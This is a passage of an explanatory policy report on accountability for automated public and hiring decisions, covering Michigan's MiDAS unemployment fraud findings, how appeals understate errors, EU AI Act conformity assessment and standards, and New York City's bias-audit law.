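Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and two fraud notices a year later, demanding repayment of $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo said she had not seen the questionnaire, and admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. The agency wrote to another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, at an address she had left, and several of its letters came back as undeliverable. It collected nearly $6,000 from her.

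Both women could have been more careful, and Mendyk conceded that she had misreported her wages, though by mistake. But many people stop reading an agency's messages once their benefits end, so their silence is very weak evidence of fraud. A better system would have treated each returned letter as a reason to stop and look for a current address.

### An appeal that did not stop the collection

A timely appeal did not necessarily prevent collection. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman received fraud notices totaling $19,910 in December 2014 and promptly protested online. The agency forwarded the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, before anyone had ruled on the protest, the agency took Bauserman's tax refund. It later examined the information he had sent, concluded there had been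 no fraud or overpayment, withdrew its findings in September and returned the money.

Calling the agency might not have helped either. In a 2021 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the head of the unit collecting overpayments had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers with questions about appeals to hang up and call customer service. Whoever answers such a call should be able to suspend collection immediately.

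An agency may worry that people will appeal just to delay payment. Suppose 100 people appeal against debts of $5,000 each, the appeals take six months, and 40 people win. If the agency waits for the appeals to finish before collecting, it receives the $300,000 it is owed, but six months late. At 5% annual interest, the delay costs it $7,500, plus any debts it can no longer collect. If it collects immediately, it takes $200,000 from 40 people who owed nothing. Waiting does much less harm unless many debtors disappear.

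### What the state found when it checked

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The following month, the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not determine fraud. The state later settled a federal lawsuit, agreeing to suspend collection and review its findings.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had never appealed:

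| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the state reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%. News reports often give a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases.

Some people still owed money after a reversal. According to the state, in most of these cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Only fraud carried the penalty, so if the state had withdrawn only the fraud finding against Cahoo, Cahoo would still have had to repay the $7,095 in benefits but not pay the $28,380 penalty.

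Fewer reversals among cases referred to an investigator may mean staff corrected some of the computer's mistakes. But staff could also make fraud findings by following the same rules as MiDAS, and the agency may have sent them a different mix of cases.

### Why few appeals do not mean few mistakes

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud findings from this period, about 7% of the total. The state later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. A manager who looked only at appeals might have missed these errors and assumed that more than nine in ten people accepted the findings.

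The same thing can happen in a small office. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly. One in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals, as do 2% of the others, and 24 appeals succeed:

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Successful appeals | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The office could report that only 4.4% of people appealed and that it had to change only 2.4% of its refusals. Both figures are correct, but 30% of the refusals were wrong. The 55% success rate of appeals overstates the error rate, because people with good grounds are more likely to appeal.

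Appeals also distort the picture of who suffers from the mistakes. An appeal takes time, documents and sometimes a lawyer, so people with the least time and money tend to appeal least. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 200 better-off claimants and 200 poorer ones. If 30% of the better-off claimants and 5% of the poorer ones appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, the office corrects 48 mistakes for the better-off group and 8 for the poorer one. An analyst who counted successful appeals would conclude that the system treated better-off claimants worse.

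### How the litigation ended

Lawsuits depend on people coming forward too, and time limits can exclude even those who do. Bauserman and others sued the agency in 2015 on behalf of everyone in their position. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). In July 2022 the court held that they could claim damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, and a court gave it final approval on 29 January 2024.

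*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people were to share the $20 million settlement, an average of nearly $6,700 each before any legal costs. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency put the number of wrongly accused people at about 40,000. The state's review helped far more people than the lawsuit and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. Michigan has also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

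A separate federal lawsuit was less successful. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (published by FindLaw). The court reasoned that each of the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could appeal at several levels before the state took any money, and that no earlier case clearly made such a procedure unlawful. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. An appeal route can therefore protect officials in court even when few people manage to use it.

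### Finding mistakes without waiting for complaints

An office can look for wrong decisions by re-examining a random sample of its refusals every month, as if each person had appealed. If it checks 200 of 1,000 refusals and finds that 60 were wrong, the true error rate is probably between 24% and 37%. Reviewing 200 cases at half an hour each takes 100 hours. The reviewer should read the file and also contact the person, since the file may not contain the facts that matter.

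Michigan's experience supports this. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency analyses 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had been involved. In 15% of them, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something new.

In another 72%, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year, and so assumed that people had worked in weeks when they had not. A single successful appeal on this point could have alerted the agency to thousands of similar cases.

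An office can require staff to record the cause whenever an appeal or a random check reveals a mistake. If the cause is a rule or a data source, staff then search for every decision that relied on it, suspend the effects and correct the results without waiting for anyone to apply. In its review, Michigan reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. Missing evidence now counted in the claimant's favour, as it should when the state is the accuser.

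Automatic correction should work only in people's favour. If the search shows that the office has overpaid someone, it needs to notify them and let them respond before reclaiming anything.

The office can run this search only if it has recorded which rules and data it used for each decision. It can test the search by marking 50 old files as having relied on a faulty data source and checking that the search finds all 50.

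## Showing that the requirements were met

The records that help an office correct its own mistakes also let a regulator or a court check whether the office did what it claims. The AI Act specifies what evidence the provider of a high-risk system must prepare. New York City has imposed a much simpler duty on employers since 2023.

### How a provider shows compliance with the AI Act

The Act requires two main bodies of evidence. The first is a *quality management system*, meaning written procedures for how the company designs, tests and monitors its AI systems, including who is responsible for what. The second is *technical documentation* of the particular system, such as where the training data came from, how the human oversight measures work and what the tests found. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible.

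Before selling the system, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment*. For most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, it does this itself. It checks its procedures and documentation against the Act and confirms that it built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Only biometric systems may need an outside body to take part, mainly when the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards.

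A bank that buys a scoring model with a CE mark therefore knows that the vendor has taken legal responsibility for it, but perhaps nobody outside the vendor has tested it. Self-assessment has advantages. The vendor knows the system best, outside assessors with the right skills are scarce, and a vendor that breaches its duties as a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a vendor that never expects an inspection has little reason to look hard for a disparity it would then have to fix.

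The European Commission explains that harmonised standards give a presumption of compliance, which moves the burden of proof to the authorities. A weak standard could therefore be harmful. If a standard on human oversight accepted a warning banner as enough protection against automation bias, an authority that thought the banner useless would have to prove it.

### One finished standard and several drafts

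The first of these standards, EN 18286:2026, is now in use. It covers quality management systems for AI providers in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, wrote it at the Commission's request. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after its reference appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert.

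The presumption of compliance covers only what the standard covers, as the European Commission noted in its request. A provider that follows EN 18286 can use it to defend its management procedures, but not to show that its model treats women fairly or that a loan officer can override the model. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, still listed the draft standards on risk management (prEN 18228), human oversight (prEN 18229-3) and bias (prEN 18283) as under development.

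The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, reports that the draft of EN 18286 failed its first vote because too few national members approved it and they represented too small a share of the population. The consultation drew 1,288 comments. Almost a year passed between the start of the consultation and the publication of the standard's reference in the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft that goes out for consultation in early 2027 would be ready only around the time the high-risk duties for listed uses begin.

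To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked in October 2025 for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If a draft passes its consultation, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. That saves months, but a provider could then follow a standard with a known flaw and still be presumed to comply.

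Some companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate may reflect good management, but it does not show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because its concept of risk and overall aims differ too much from the Act's.

### Whether a technical standard can settle what is fair

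The case for a standard is that engineers need something they can test. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 classifications of AI risks, almost none of which show how to turn a named risk into a test. They add that regulations are written as if evaluators can break "fairness" down into measurable criteria, but offer little guidance on how.

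One worked example assesses the risk of leaking personal data, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials with no examples of doing so, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The method converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and bases the grade on the worst result, which here gives an E, the lowest grade. The average of 45% would have hidden how quickly the rate rose when the model was given examples.

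Even this test contains a value judgement. The highest severity starts at 60% when the model leaks data that a user typed in, but at 30% when it leaks training data, because people do not know that the training data include them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, which sells audits, and they publish their thresholds in full only for worked examples. Withholding thresholds would be a serious problem in a fairness audit. Suppose two auditors measure a gap of four percentage points in false positive rates. If one calls a gap serious from three points and the other from five, the same system gets two grades, and the customer cannot see why.

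The Commission's own checklist favours measurable requirements. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. A second laboratory can reproduce a measured gap in error rates but not the judgement that the gap is justified. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A requirement for a stop button fits that rule much better than one on a reviewer's daily caseload.

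Another limit of the draft on bias is that, as ETUC describes it, it covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, in line with their specifications. Suppose a vendor deliberately scores applicants higher for an unbroken work history, and women score lower as a result. The vendor could argue that the standard does not apply because the system works as specified, even though the scoring rule might still count as indirect discrimination.

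A standard could usefully specify how to calculate each fairness measure, how large a sample must be, how to report uncertainty, and what to record before testing. It should leave the choice of measure and the acceptable gap to someone accountable for those decisions, and require that person to publish the reasons. Providers would get less certainty than they want, but no single number suits hiring, loans and benefits.

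### Who writes the standards

A harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, yet most of the people who draft it are anonymous to the public. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. Its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing other members' identities or employers when passing on what they heard in meetings, unless those members consent.

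Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominate the committee. It asked for members' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes to be made public. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the European Ombudsman announced an investigation into how the Commission handles the matter.

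In its reply, the European Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that companies should be included because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users. Yet it conceded that it holds no official statistics on whom members represent. Of the 195 people eligible for the survey, 146 responded, and ETUC cautions that the responses may not be representative. An "independent" could also be a consultant with large clients, and the campaigners wanted to know about such ties.

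The number of participants is a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay several employees to attend every meeting for years. The EU funds some groups to balance this, including the trade union confederation, which gets about €366,000 a year for its work on standards of every kind. These groups have some power. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the European Commission (2025) said in January 2025 that more fundamental rights experts were taking part than in standards work for other product safety laws.

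The Commission defends secrecy by arguing that a draft has no legal effect and that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The first point is correct, but by the time a standard has legal effect, it is too late to influence the text. The public consultation helps, but it mainly reaches people who already know about it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudswoman had asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve transparency. Publishing affiliations would be an easy first step and would not reveal any draft text.

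### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a fairness duty that took effect without much enforcement. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city have needed an independent bias audit done within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

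The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. The city requires this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A hypothetical tool shows why the combinations matter:

| Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 white men | 40 | 1.00 |
| 100 white women | 20 | 0.50 |
| 100 Black men | 20 | 0.50 |
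| 100 Black women | 40 | 1.00 |

The tool selects 30% of men and 30% of women, and 30% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is 1.00 for both sex and race. The problem appears only when the rates are broken down by sex and race together.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, then 3% of women and 7% of men get an interview, a ratio of 0.43.

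The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although a ratio below four-fifths may help a rejected applicant sue under discrimination law. Publicity is meant to push employers towards fairer tools, but that works only if they publish, and the law makes publishing easy to avoid. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules interpret narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with the résumé can decide that it is not covered, and outsiders cannot easily check.

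Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, used no such tool or decided that the law did not cover theirs, so the low number of published audits does not prove widespread violations. It does show that the law failed to give applicants the information it was meant to provide.

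The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

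Relying on complaints was bound to fail, because an applicant who never receives a notice does not know that a tool was used. The sanction was weak mainly because employers were unlikely to be caught, and less because the fines were low. The first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500, but each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used a tool for 250 days could owe up to $374,000 for the missing audit alone.

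New York City makes the results public but does not require employers to act on them. The EU's AI Act does require providers to reduce harmful bias, though only the authorities see most of the evidence. A better law would combine public results with a duty to justify or correct a large gap.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, went further than New York's. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, and required most deployers to carry out yearly impact assessments. An employer would have had to act on a bad result as well as report it. Governor Jared Polis asked for changes when he signed the law, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Pressure to rewrite it continued, so employers in Colorado should consult the current statute rather than descriptions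 of the 2024 version.

### What happens inside organisations

The people who put laws and standards into practice also have other work to do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Practitioners have become more aware of fairness and related concerns, companies have made responsible AI work more routine, and more teams use toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners lack training and support from their organisation, and the tools often don't fit the product they are building.

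Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore provides good evidence of the obstacles people report, but poor evidence of whether a particular toolkit makes any system fairer. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

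*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* shows how AI projects can lose track of a fairness requirement. Its interviewees, who had worked in 23 countries, described inconsistent documentation and stakeholders who interpreted the same requirement differently. Some interviewees at first confused fairness with accuracy. As an example of a vague requirement, the study cites one from earlier research, that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Developers cannot test that, and a lender that followed it literally could not consider income.

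Several causes reinforce one another:

- **Vague terms.** A team that has not defined fairness cannot fail a fairness test, so nobody notices that the work is missing.
- **Missing data.** The interviewees reported unrepresentative data and poor labels. Without enough cases from a group, even a clear requirement produces no reliable result.
- **Deadlines.** A missing feature is obvious on launch day, while a disparity may take a year to appear.
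- **No owner.** Earlier research cited in the study lists a lack of accountability among the reasons for inconsistent practice. If the data scientist, the lawyer and the product manager each expect another to act, all three can do their own jobs properly and still launch an untested model.
- **Weak sanctions.** New York suggests that a manager who skips the audit will probably hear nothing about it.

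More training addresses only part of this problem. A company could also give one named person the power to delay a launch, and set up its release software to block any version without a fairness result on file. Skipping the test would then delay the product, just as a missing feature does. A team could still choose an easy test, so someone outside the team should approve the requirement.

Deng and colleagues want regulators to value substantive accountability over procedural compliance, and to write rules that companies can realistically carry out. These aims can conflict, because a procedure is easy to carry out and inspect, whereas finding out whether people get fair decisions takes data, time and judgement. Regulators will be tempted to settle for checking the procedure, especially when they have few staff.

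### What an outside judge should ask to see

Suppose a court or regulator is examining a benefits office that uses a model to recommend refusals. The office will probably offer policies and certificates first. Each kind of document supports a limited conclusion:

| Document | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice from before launch | Someone compared the calculation with the statute | That the advice was right, or that the office followed it |
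| Quality management certificate | The provider has procedures for building and checking systems | That this system is fair |
| Declaration of conformity | The provider accepts legal responsibility | That anyone outside the company tested the system |
| Record of the fairness choice | Who chose the measure and limit, and when | That the choice was reasonable |
| Bias audit | The gap on certain data at a certain date | That the gap is justified, or that it is the same today |
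| Organisational chart and training records | Somebody has the job of overseeing the system | That this person has time to do it |
| Log of overrides | How often reviewers disagree with the model | That they disagree in the right cases |
| Seeded-error test | How many known errors reviewers catch | How well they handle questions of judgement |
| Appeal records | Some of the mistakes and their causes | The total number of mistakes |
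| Random recheck of decisions | Roughly how many decisions are wrong | That the rechecker had all the facts |

The evidence in the last row is the most valuable for someone who wants to know how the system treats people. It is also the least likely to exist, because the office has to pay for work that may embarrass it. A certificate is easy to produce and reassuring to read, but it is several steps away from any real decision.

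A judge can learn a lot by choosing which files to examine, because the office would pick good ones. If the office cannot reconstruct one refusal in five, a random sample of 10 refusals has an 89% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 20 has a 99% chance. For each file, the judge should ask for the data and model version used, the reviewer's actions and the time they took, and the letter the person received.

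A record's date matters as much as its contents. A fairness measure chosen on 3 March, before testing on 20 March, is much better evidence than one that first appears in the report of the results. The judge should also ask for tests that the system failed. If a company has tested a complex model for two years and recorded no failures, it was very lucky, set easy tests or discarded the bad results.

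Some records will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a change of software. The person who was refused a benefit had no control over that, and usually has no other way to prove what happened. If the office cannot show how it reached a decision, it should have a person make a new one.
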